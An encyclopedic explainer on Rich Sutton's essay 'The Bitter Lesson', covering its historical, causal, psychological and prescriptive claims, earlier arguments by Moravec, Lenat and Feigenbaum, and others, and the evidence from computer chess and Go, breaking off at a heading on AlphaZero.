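# Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" (2019): the argument, the replies and the evidence

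## What the essay claims, and the terms it uses

The "bitter lesson" is the thesis that, in the history of artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that can use more and more computation end up outperforming systems that people build around their own knowledge of a task. The name comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay that the computer scientist Rich Sutton published on his website on 13 March 2019. The essay is about 1,100 words long and contains no graphs, formulas or references. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it perhaps the most influential essay in the history of AI and said that people have used it to justify building ever bigger large language models, which are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text.

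Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2025) gave him and his former doctoral supervisor Andrew Barto the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for laying the field's foundations from the 1980s on. It singled out temporal difference learning, a technique in which a program repeatedly predicts how well things will turn out and corrects each prediction using the next one, without waiting for the final result. In 2019 Sutton was working at the University of Alberta and at the AI company DeepMind. He had a stake in the contest he described, because reinforcement learning is a general method, and he told Patel that he had always been rooting for simple basic principles.

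### The terms

A *general method* works across many tasks without anyone redesigning it for each one. Sutton names two kinds, search and learning. *Search* means finding a good action or answer by generating many candidates and evaluating them. A chess program, for example, plays out sequences of possible moves and replies, then scores the resulting positions. A faster machine lets it look further ahead. *Learning* means adjusting a system's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, from data or experience instead of writing the behaviour by hand. In *self-play*, a game program learns from games against itself, and a faster machine lets it play more of them. Sutton groups search and learning together because both turn extra computation into better performance without new human insight each time.

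*Domain knowledge* is what people know about a particular task, such as chess strategy or how the vocal tract shapes sounds. A programmer can build it into a system as rules, hand-designed measurements of the input, or the structure of the system itself.

An *inductive bias*, or prior, is an assumption built into a learning system that makes it favour some solutions before it sees any data. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from agreement with the training examples. Mitchell argued that agreement with the examples is never enough to make that choice. Infinitely many curves fit any handful of points on a graph, so choosing one to predict the next point requires some further assumption. Someone who fits a straight line, for example, assumes that the process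 behind the data is simple.

Assumptions can also be built into the structure of a neural network. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) compares two common kinds of layer. In a fully connected layer, every input can affect every output, which assumes very little. A *convolutional* layer applies the same small filter at each position in an image, which assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Both assumptions hold for most photographs, so the network needs fewer examples. An assumption that does not fit the task hinders learning.

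*Compute* is the amount of calculation a system uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. Intel's *Moore's Law* (2023) describes *Moore's law* as the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years with minimal rise in cost. Gordon Moore, one of Intel's founders, predicted a doubling every year in 1965 and revised the period to two years in 1975. Sutton relies on a broader trend, an exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation, which he calls the law's generalization. The amount of computation a dollar buys is usually called *price-performance*. It can keep improving after transistor counts stall, and the reverse can also happen, so the two need to be measured separately.

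### The argument

Sutton writes that most AI research has proceeded as if the computation available to a program were constant. On that assumption, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But the assumption is false over any period slightly longer than a typical research project, because far more computation becomes available. Researchers who need a result soon get one by building in what they know about the task. Meanwhile, computation keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use it keep improving.

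Sutton gives three reasons why researchers who build human knowledge into their systems do not simply take advantage of new computation as it becomes available. First, the time they spend encoding expertise is time they do not spend on methods that scale. Second, they become committed to the approach they have invested in. Third, human knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it less able to benefit from search and learning.

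The essay's historical argument rests on four cases. In chess, a computer using massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In Go, a similar reversal came twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning by self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models outperformed systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract in the 1970s, and deep learning has since moved further away from such knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

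From these Sutton draws four numbered observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. Doing so always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher personally.
3. In the long run it reaches a plateau, and it even inhibits further progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning.

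The third claim is the most ambitious. A plateau would only mean that the returns to expertise run out. Inhibiting progress would mean that the field would have advanced faster without the expertise, which is much harder to establish from a few success stories.

The essay closes with two lessons. The first is the great power of general methods that keep improving as computation grows. Search and learning are the only two that seem to Sutton to do so without limit. The second is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them, including simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. Sutton argues that these all belong to a complicated outside world, and that designers should build in only the "meta-methods" that can discover such things and capture their complexity.

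That advice went against a serious research programme, some of it at DeepMind, where Sutton also worked. Nine months earlier, Battaglia and colleagues, most of them at the company, had argued for giving neural networks a built-in capacity to represent objects and the relations between them. They wanted systems that could recombine familiar parts in new ways, and they argued that researchers did not have to choose between hand-engineering and learning everything from data.

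Sutton's essay is less absolute than the slogan it became. He concedes that using knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", but says that in practice they tend to. He also accepts that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain kinds of invariance. This fits poorly with his closing advice against building in symmetries, because people who use convolution build in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, which is itself a symmetry. Sutton gives no rule for telling acceptable assumptions, such as convolution, from unacceptable ones.

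### Four claims that need different evidence

Sutton's essay makes at least four claims, and much of the argument about it goes wrong because people test one claim and draw conclusions about another. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of whether language models can replace specialised systems, finds the same problem with the word "replacement". A model may match a specialised system's accuracy but not its robustness, or it may only call on the specialised system to do the work.

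The *historical* claim is that knowledge-based systems led at first and general methods later overtook them. Case histories can test this if they include fields where general methods never overtook knowledge-based ones. Sutton chose his four cases because they were among the most prominent, so they illustrate the pattern but are weak evidence of how common it is. He has since called the lesson an empirical observation about a particular 70 years and said it need not hold for the next 70.

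The *causal* claim is that general methods won because computation became cheaper. Even a correct history does not establish this, because over the same decades digital data became plentiful and researchers invented better algorithms. Testing the claim requires varying computation while holding the other factors fixed, or at least estimating how much each contributed. Battaglia and colleagues accept part of the causal claim, though they oppose Sutton's advice. They write that structured methods mattered so much in earlier eras partly because data and computing were expensive and strong assumptions let a system learn from fewer examples. But they list data alongside computing, while Sutton's argument rests on computing alone.

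The *psychological* claim is that researchers resist the lesson because they find it painful. Sutton writes of psychological commitments, and of chess researchers who "were not good losers". In the Patel interview, he said he was speculating about why people get locked in. The best figures come from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of people working on natural language processing (NLP). Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that solving some important problems in the field would require strong assumptions designed by experts. So slightly more than half of these researchers did not accept Sutton's advice three years after he gave it, but they may have had good reasons to disagree. Showing the kind of resistance Sutton describes would require finding researchers who kept using a method after the evidence had turned against it.

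The *prescriptive* claim is that researchers should stop building human knowledge into their systems. It does not follow from the other three claims alone, because it also depends on a forecast that computation will keep getting cheaper and a view about how long one is willing to wait. A hospital that wants a working diagnostic tool next year could accept Sutton's whole history and still hire radiologists to help design it. The advice also does not rule out working on a single problem. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) endorses the lesson but distinguishes domain knowledge from domain specialization. It argues that, as scaling proceeds, people will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

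### The soft reading and the hard reading

Readers also disagree about how strong a claim the essay makes. Rogers (2026) distinguishes two versions in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*. The *soft* version is that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to those that rely on computation, while the *hard* version is that scale is all you need.

The soft reading is close to what Sutton wrote. When Patel put a version of it to him, saying that hand-tuning by researchers works but scales much worse than computation, Sutton answered "Yep". The hard reading also has some support in the text, notably his sentence that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". But leveraging computation requires a method that can use it, and someone has to find that method. In his passage on speech recognition, Sutton names two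 conditions for success, that massive computation became available and that someone found a way to put it to good use. The hard reading leaves out the second condition, or at least treats it as already met.

*Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) traces the popular belief that "Scale Is All You Need" to the essay, but leaves open whether the misinterpretation was Sutton's or his readers'. It argues that scale is necessary but cannot by itself explain recent progress or show where to go next. The 2022 survey asked NLP researchers about a precise form of the hard reading: whether, given the computing power and data that could exist this century, scaled-up versions of existing techniques will be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field. Only 17% agreed. Respondents had guessed that 47% would, the survey's widest gap between predicted and actual agreement. The survey is now four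 years old and its sample leaned towards Twitter users, but the result suggests that people mostly attributed the hard reading to each other. In the 2026 ICLR post that accompanies the slides, Rogers still doubted that many NLP researchers are seriously committed to it.

### When does the general method overtake?

The soft reading depends on the words "in the long run". A hypothetical example with made-up numbers shows how long that might be.

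Suppose two programs play a board game and have ratings on an open-ended scale, like chess players. The hand-built program starts at 2,000, and its experts add 10 points a year. The general program starts at 1,700 and gains 50 points each time its compute doubles. If a fixed budget buys twice the compute every two years, that comes to 25 points a year. The general program therefore closes the 300-point gap at 15 points a year and draws level in year 20, when both stand at 2,200. In symbols, with a starting lead *L*, a gain of *g* points per doubling, *T* years per doubling and a hand-built gain of *h* points a year:

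years to crossing = *L* ÷ (*g*/*T* − *h*) = 300 ÷ (50/2 − 10) = 20

The table varies the pace of the doublings. The last column adds Sutton's plateau by assuming that the experts run out of ideas after ten years and the hand-built program stays at 2,100.

| Compute doubles | Crossing if experts keep adding 10 points a year | Crossing if the hand-built program stops at 2,100 |
|---|---|---|
| every year | year 7.5 | year 7.5 |
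| every 2 years | year 20 | year 16 |
| every 3 years | year 45 | year 24 |
| every 5 years | never | year 40 |
| every 2 years for a decade, then every 4 | year 70 | year 22 |

The crossing date is very sensitive to the doubling time. Stretching the doubling time from two years to three moves the crossing from year 20 to year 45. At five years per doubling, the two programs improve at the same rate and the gap never closes. But once the hand-built program plateaus, the general one must eventually pass it as long as the doublings continue, however slow they are. Sutton's prediction therefore depends at least as much on the claim that expertise stops producing improvements as on the claim that compute gets cheaper.

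"Eventually" can also mean a long time in a researcher's career. Five years in, with doublings every two years, the hand-built program still leads by 225 points. A researcher on a five-year grant who chose it would have been right by every measure available at the time. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) accepts that scale will eventually work, but adds that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence".

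A fixed gain per doubling is a simplification, but not a far-fetched one. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) reports that in machine translation, each equal step up in measured quality has required doubling the training text. Those doublings were of data, though, and cheaper chips don't automatically bring more data. Each step also takes twice as much as the one before. In the invented game, the general program's first 50 points take one extra unit of compute and its tenth 50 points take 512. A fixed budget can cover that only if the price of compute falls steeply, which is why Sutton bases his explanation on that price. A rich laboratory could instead catch up immediately, without relying on Moore's law, by spending 64 times as much on day one to buy six doublings at once.

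The example can also help distinguish harmful kinds of knowledge from harmless ones. Suppose someone adds game knowledge to the general program and raises its starting rating by 100 points. If the program still gains 50 points per doubling, it stays 100 points ahead of the plain version permanently, a lead of four years when doublings come every two years. If the addition complicates the program so that it gains only 30 points per doubling, the plain version catches up in ten years. Sutton's claim that human knowledge complicates methods amounts to saying that most additions reduce the gain per doubling, though his acceptance of convolution suggests that some do not.

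## Who said it before 2019

### The knowledge principle

Sutton attacks a position that had its own research programme. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, called it the *knowledge principle*, the idea that a program performs a task at a high level "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". They thought that researchers already understood general reasoning methods well enough and that the bottleneck was knowledge.

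Their evidence came mostly from *expert systems*, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists. Dendral, which Feigenbaum helped to build at Stanford in the 1960s, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one formula, C20H43N, topology alone allowed nearly 43 million arrangements of the atoms. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut this to 14.7 million. Rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum, and some basic chemistry, cut it to 1.07 million, and rules for reading a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum left only one. Lenat and Feigenbaum noted that a machine with 43 million processors could provide the same speed-up, perhaps by 1995, but that in 1965 one could already ask a chemist. Part of the reduction came from extra measurements, though, because the NMR rules could only be applied once the molecule's NMR spectrum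 had been measured.

Lenat and Feigenbaum also had a general argument against relying on faster machines. As a made-up example, suppose a program must make *n* choices in a row with ten options each, which gives 10ⁿ possibilities. A machine 1,000 times as fast can handle three more choices in the same time. Knowledge that rules out half the options at every step leaves 5ⁿ possibilities, which is a saving of a factor of about 1,000 at ten choices and about a million at twenty. The saving from knowledge therefore grows with the number of choices, while the gain from the faster machine stays the same. But this argument treats faster hardware as a one-off gain. If computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, the number of choices a program can handle rises by a steady amount each year. Lenat and Feigenbaum also accepted that a big enough speed-up could be sufficient for tasks with a fixed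 target, such as beating every human at chess.

Expert systems needed only 50 to 1,000 rules to be competent at many narrow tasks, but they were known to fail abruptly outside those tasks. A skin-disease program might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed giving the programs more knowledge. In the Cyc project, Lenat's team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and encoded what each writer had assumed the reader already knew. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that fewer than a million entries would bring a significant improvement, and that the work would take about a decade, 200 person-years and $50 million.

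They planned for the program to learn, but only after about a decade of coding by hand. It would then spend about a decade learning mainly by reading, and after that it would make discoveries of its own. They rejected learning from scratch, and their list of things that researchers wished were true includes "If only our neural net were big enough."

### Moravec and raw power

Eleven years earlier the roboticist Hans Moravec, then a doctoral student at Stanford, had argued nearly the opposite. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) estimated that the human visual system performs about 10,000 simple operations a second, such as edge detection, each on a whole million-point image. The PDP-10, a standard computer in AI laboratories, would have needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. A second estimate, based on the number of neurons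 and how often they can fire, also showed a shortfall by a factor of about a million. Moravec believed that this gap distorted the field by forcing researchers to look for efficient methods that might not exist. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly," comparing AI to aviation, where refinements of wing design came after engines were strong enough.

Moravec was optimistic because electronics were getting cheaper. A transistor cost $100 in 1951. By 1976, one inside a pocket calculator cost about a twentieth of a cent, which meant the price had fallen roughly tenfold every five years. He expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that, so that computing power equal to a human brain's would cost $1 million by about 1986. He urged the field to recognise its "desperate need for more computing" and do something about it.

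In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), John McCarthy, who had founded Moravec's laboratory, doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He called Moravec's statement that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known "simply false". By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if speed was all he lacked, he should have been able to demonstrate a slow solution. This objection is good for a task that a program can do once, slowly, but weaker when researchers must run a program thousands of times to find out what works, or when the program has to learn from many examples. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's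 millionfold increase.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, returned to the estimate using the retina, whose function scientists understand fairly well. The retina detects edges or motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Moravec counted in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

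1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

The second step assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful calculation per unit of volume as the retina. Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine. Its specialized chips did the work of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the comparison adds little support to his estimate.

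He now expected computers costing about $1,000 to reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s, and later forecasters adapted his method. His new figures also show how far off his first forecast was. By his account, 1 MIPS cost $1,000 in 1990, so matching the brain's computing power would have cost $100 billion, 100,000 times what he had predicted for 1986. His higher estimate for the brain accounts for a factor of about 100 in that error, and hardware accounts for the rest.

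The 1998 article's historical argument is more useful for judging Sutton's causal claim. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became 100,000 times as powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because funding had tightened, more groups shared it, and they bought cheaper machines. From 1990 the power per program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across country. Moravec concluded that AI had stalled for thirty years because it lacked computing power. This history comes close to a natural experiment, because for three decades time passed without the typical AI program gaining computing power. However, it does not isolate the effect of processing speed, because memory grew in step with it and digital data were becoming more plentiful.

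It is also unclear whether progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one available to anybody, a question Hanson and Moravec (1998) discussed in a published exchange about the article. Robin Hanson pointed out that if it depends on the typical computer, the field could advance faster by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest.

Moravec also noticed that learning replaced hand-coding as computers got faster. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

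### Linguists, text and the web

The statistical side's most famous line comes from Frederick Jelinek, who led speech recognition research at IBM. In the popular version, performance goes up "every time I fire a linguist". Rogers's ICLR slides present it as the bitter lesson of language processing before deep learning. Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek* describes the wording and date as unclear, and cites a textbook by Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin for Jelinek's own recollection: "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up". In a mailing-list discussion, *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics*, Cox (2010) added that Jelinek seemed in 2004 to trace the remark, with some qualifications, to a 1988 paper of his on evaluating grammars, but Cox did not know whether the paper was ever published. The remark is about linguists' expertise and includes no figures or mention of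 hardware prices.

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) measured how much existing algorithms improved with more training text. They worked at Microsoft Research and wanted a better grammar checker, and they tried adding text before trying to invent a better algorithm. The task was to choose the right word from a set that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". It suited the experiment because any well-edited text already contains the correct answers, so nobody had to label it. Earlier researchers had trained on less than a million words. Banko and Brill collected a billion and tested each algorithm on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, so each tenfold increase brought a similar gain, and accuracy was still rising at a billion words.

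Banko and Brill reported in a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, that the ranking of the algorithms changed as the amount of text grew. The simplest algorithm, which mostly stored which word had appeared most often between the same two neighbours, was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. The algorithm that came last at a million words improved significantly with more text. Anyone choosing a method on the usual million-word collection could therefore have chosen badly. The amount of text also mattered more than the choice of algorithm, since the worst performer with about 20 million words beat the best with one million.

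Letting several algorithms vote on the answer, a popular way to get more out of limited text, also became less useful as the amount of text grew. Voting helped with small collections, added little beyond a million words and reduced accuracy on the largest. This fits Sutton's account of short-term improvements that fade with scale.

But the experiment did not show that linguistic knowledge becomes useless. The algorithm that fell to last place used only the neighbouring words, while the others in the main experiment also used a wider window and, in some cases, parts of speech, a classification that comes from grammarians. Banko and Brill also examined one algorithm's remaining errors at a billion words. They attributed 57% to contexts missing from the training text and another 42% to contexts that the algorithm's features could not tell apart, which more text would not have fixed. They advised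 the field to build larger annotated collections and spend less effort comparing algorithms on small ones.

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, extended the argument to the web. The three Google researchers pointed to a collection of a trillion words that their company had released in 2006. It was full of errors and had no expert annotation, but it was a million times the size of the Brown Corpus, a standard collection. In their experience, "simple models and a lot of data" always beat more elaborate models with less data. In machine translation, for example, huge tables of memorised phrases had replaced systems based on elaborate grammatical rules. They also cited a program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs, which worked poorly until its collection grew from thousands of pictures to millions.

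Halevy and colleagues' main comparison gives the simple model more data, so it can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the data. A fair test would give both models the same data. Banko and Brill did this, and the simplest method finished last. Halevy and colleagues had a better argument about cost. One project had spent $10,000 a page encoding a chemistry textbook for a computer to reason with, and nobody could afford that for the trillion pages of the web. They thought speech recognition and translation had succeeded because people transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, which produces training examples.

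In "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira advised researchers to "follow the data", especially unlabelled data. They also recommended relying on words themselves and distrusted abstract representations with no counterpart in language. That part of their advice has aged badly, because today's language models depend on learned representations of that kind.

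### Sutton in 2001

Sutton had already reached part of his 2019 conclusion by a different argument. In a short note dated 12 November 2001, he complained that AI researchers praised systems that worked mainly because their designers had some insight into a particular problem (Sutton, 2001). He wrote that such a system could not grow beyond what a few programmers can hold in their heads.

Three days later, Sutton (2001), in *Verification, The Key to AI*, turned the complaint into the principle that an AI system can build and maintain only as much knowledge as it can check without human help. His main example was chess, where early programmers wrote rules for which moves to make in which positions. As the rules multiplied, they interacted in unexpected ways and needed constant repair. This approach lost to "brute force" search, which can check a move by working out where it leads. Deep Blue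 could check its moves this way but not its method of scoring positions, which people had tuned. The backgammon program TD-Gammon also improved its own scoring. Sutton raised the same question about large databases such as Cyc, and complained that they relied totally on people to build and maintain them. On Lenat and Feigenbaum's schedule, coding by hand should have given way to reading several years earlier.

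In these notes, Sutton treated human attention as the limit and did not mention the falling cost of computation. He proposed testing built-in knowledge by whether the system can find out for itself that the knowledge is wrong. The 2019 essay lacks this test and sets a less strict standard. Convolution, which Sutton accepted in 2019, would fail the test because a vision network cannot revise the assumption behind convolution if that assumption turns out not to fit.

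### What was new in 2019

| Source | Scarce resource | Falling hardware cost as the cause? | Advice to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Compute | Yes | Get far more computing power and experiment |
| Moravec, 1998 | Compute | Yes | Mainly a forecast |
| Jelinek's remark | Not stated | No | Only implied |
| Banko and Brill, 2001 | Labelled text | No | Build larger annotated collections |
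| Sutton, 2001 | Human attention | No | Make systems that check their own knowledge |
| Halevy and colleagues, 2009 | Data | No | Use plentiful unlabelled data |
| Sutton, 2019 | Compute | Yes | Build in only methods of discovery |

Sutton's explanation based on cheaper hardware was therefore 43 years old when he published it, and his psychological claim had precedents on both sides of the debate. Lenat and Feigenbaum accused their opponents of "physics-envy" and called their own view unpalatable "even to us, their advocates", because it was inelegant. Moravec complained of scientific snobbery among researchers who wanted to find the laws of intelligence. Halevy and colleagues also told researchers to give up on elegant theories, but they did so to defend learning from data. People on opposing sides could all accuse their rivals of disliking an inelegant truth, so the accusation is poor evidence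 for any of their views.

Sutton added a generalisation by combining Moravec's price argument with his own distrust of hand-maintained knowledge, applying both to four fields, and identifying search and learning as the methods that benefit from cheap computation. The timing helped, since Go programs had recently beaten the best human players and OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) had reported rapid growth in the computation used for the largest training runs. Sutton barely discusses data, which was treated as the scarce resource both by Banko and Brill and by Halevy and colleagues. He mentions "huge training sets" once, in his passage on speech.

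He also judged past researchers more harshly than Moravec had. Moravec thought that hand-crafted programs gave the best results on a 1-MIPS computer, so researchers had done what their machines allowed. Sutton called the effort to build in human ways of thinking "a colossal waste" of researchers' time. That judgement depends on his claim that built-in knowledge inhibits progress, a claim none of the earlier writers had made in such general terms.

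## The historical record in chess and Go

Games are the easiest part of Sutton's history to check, because the rules stay fixed and programs can play each other thousands of times. Ratings in both chess and Go use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 75%.

### How a chess program searches

*IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) explains that modern chess programs follow a design Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The program plays out moves and replies to a set depth, and an *evaluation function* scores each resulting position, usually in units of a pawn. The *minimax* rule works backward from these scores to the current position, taking the highest available score at the program's turns and the lowest at the opponent's. Suppose move A lets the opponent choose between positions worth +3 and −5 to the program, while move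 B offers a choice between +1 and 0. Move A is worth −5 and move B 0, so the program plays B.

Chess has far too many lines of play for a computer to search every one to the end of the game. If it could, its evaluation function would only have to distinguish wins, draws and losses. Instead, programs have had to combine search with some knowledge of what makes a position good.

Programmers measure search depth in *plies*, which are single moves by either player. *Alpha-beta pruning* lets a program search deeper by dropping a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. This roughly doubles the depth the program can reach if it tries good moves first, and it works in any game of this type. *Quiescence search* continues past the depth limit while captures are available, so that the program doesn't score a position halfway through an exchange of queens. It relies on the knowledge that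 captures make chess positions unstable.

Hsu cites an early measurement in which quiescence search was worth four extra plies. Searching four plies deeper usually multiplies the number of positions by up to a thousand, while quiescence search multiplies it by only two to four. This one piece of chess understanding was therefore worth as much as a computer perhaps 250 to 500 times as fast. Programs with quiescence search could still use faster hardware, and every modern chess program has some version of it.

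### What extra search was worth

The first chess programmers tried to imitate human thinking. David Wilkins's PARADISE, a late program of this kind from around 1980, could find deep winning combinations while examining very few moves, but only in sharp middlegame positions. By then faster programs had taken the lead. Hsu credits Chess 4.5 with first showing, in the late 1970s, that emphasizing speed might be more fruitful. Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Laboratories, became the first program to reach national master level in the early 1980s.

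Ken Thompson, one of Belle's builders, measured the value of deeper search by having the machine play copies of itself that searched one ply less deeply. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects Thompson's results and later ones, and reports a much larger experiment with a commercial program, Fritz 6.

| Program | Depths in plies | Rating gain per extra ply | Games per match |
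|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, 1982 | 3 to 8 | 246 | 20 |
| Belle, 1983 | 4 to 9 | 217 | 20 |
| Hitech, 1990 | 4 to 9 | 195 | 16 |
| Lotech, 1990 | 4 to 9 | 232 | 16 |
| Fritz 6, 2000 | 5 to 12 | 159 at the start, 84 at the end | 1,050 to 3,000 |

Lotech was a version of Hitech with some of its chess knowledge removed. It gained more from each extra ply than Hitech did, which is what Sutton would predict if knowledge makes a program less able to benefit from computation. But Heinz calculated that a match needs at least 1,000 games to detect changes of this kind, and the earlier experiments all used far fewer, so the difference between Hitech and Lotech could easily be luck.

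Fritz played enough games to show with 95% confidence that the returns to search were diminishing. The deeper-searching version came to win less and draw more, with draws rising from 31% of games to 52%, but it did not lose more often. Hsu's rule of thumb was that searching four plies deeper meant examining about a thousand times as many positions, so one ply is about two and a half doublings of computing power. Belle was therefore gaining about 90 to 100 rating points per doubling, and Fritz at 12 plies only about 34, though the Fritz figure is rough because its search was selective. Deeper search helped at every depth that anyone tested, as Sutton's argument requires, but the gain per doubling shrank as play improved.

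### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match in May 1997, used 30 processors to control 480 custom chess chips. It searched about 200 million positions a second, usually to a depth of about 12 plies and as far as 40 along forcing lines.

Sutton calls this "a simpler, search-based approach", but the designers describe a much larger role for chess knowledge. In 1996 an earlier version was level with Kasparov after four games, but then he identified its weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed alone had not been enough and that Kasparov had exploited gaps in the machine's knowledge. The team therefore decided to put as much adjustable chess knowledge on the chip as possible and made speed the second priority. More software work could have made the system two to four times faster, but they spent the time on chess knowledge instead.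 They also changed the weights of some features between games of the 1997 match.

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, in a response to Sutton's essay, calls Deep Blue a hybrid of massive search and deep expertise. He draws on an overview paper by three of the machine's designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu, which describes about 8,000 features for evaluating positions. One concerned rooks, which are stronger on files without pawns in the way. If the pawn in front of a rook could capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value of an open file, because the pawn might soon leave the file. The designers considered this feature critical in the second game against Kasparov. The paper also describes an opening book of about 4,000 positions, which Joel Benjamin and three other grandmasters prepared by hand.

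Still, there is a good case that Deep Blue won because of search. Kasparov knew far more about chess than the machine did. According to *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001), Kasparov examined about two positions a second, while Deep Blue examined 200 million. *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program* (Fogel, Hays and colleagues, 2004) attributed fifty years of progress in computer chess mostly to faster hardware and straightforward software optimisation. Schaeffer credited hardware too, but also a better understanding of the problems and major algorithmic insights.

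The rematch can't settle this, because between 1996 and 1997 the number of features rose from about 6,400 to 8,000 and the number of chess chips from 216 to 480. Six games are also a small sample, and properly dividing the credit between chess knowledge and computing power requires ratings for many programs over many years.

Sutton is therefore right about the chess result and the need for massive search, but he oversimplifies the method. The chess example supports his historical claim only if "search-based" includes a program with thousands of handmade features. It is weak evidence for his causal claim, because nobody has shown that the extra speed would have won without the extra knowledge.

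Sutton's account of the losing side is more doubtful. He says most computer-chess researchers were dismayed by Deep Blue's win, but fast search had dominated the field for nearly two decades, and Hsu describes all modern chess machines as clones of Chess 4.5 in one way or another. Some AI researchers were unhappy, including John McCarthy, who complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated on breeding racing fruit flies. But he was objecting that the contest had taught science too little, which doesn't make him a bad loser.

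### Go before and after AlphaGo

A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and games last nearly twice as long. Evaluating positions was an even bigger obstacle for programs. A chess program can get a rough score by counting pieces, but in Go the value of a stone depends on whether its whole group will survive, which may depend on stones across the board. For decades programmers wrote rules and patterns for judging groups and territory, but their programs still played at the level of weak amateurs.

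The first big improvement came in 2006, when Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone used *Monte Carlo tree search*. This method builds its search tree gradually:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves that have done well so far, while giving some attention to moves it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position.
3. It estimates the position's value. The early programs did this by playing random or nearly random moves to the end of the game and checking who had won.
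4. It updates the average result of every move on the path, then starts again.

After thousands of repetitions, the program plays the move it has tried most often. The statistics replace a handwritten evaluation function, and more computation makes them more reliable. Such programs reached strong amateur level over the next decade, often with some Go patterns added to guide the random moves.

DeepMind's AlphaGo replaced most of this guesswork with neural networks that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. DeepMind (2017) acknowledged that the versions before AlphaGo Zero first trained on thousands of human games and then improved through self-play. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

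AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and learned only from self-play. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that it had a rating of 5,185 after 40 days of training, against 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. DeepMind's most informative comparison was with AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but started from human games and kept handmade features. AlphaGo Zero won by 89 games to 11. This is the best evidence in either game for Sutton's claim that human knowledge can hold a system back, although it compares two finished programs rather than two training runs matched for size and length.

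### AlphaZero and what stayed built in

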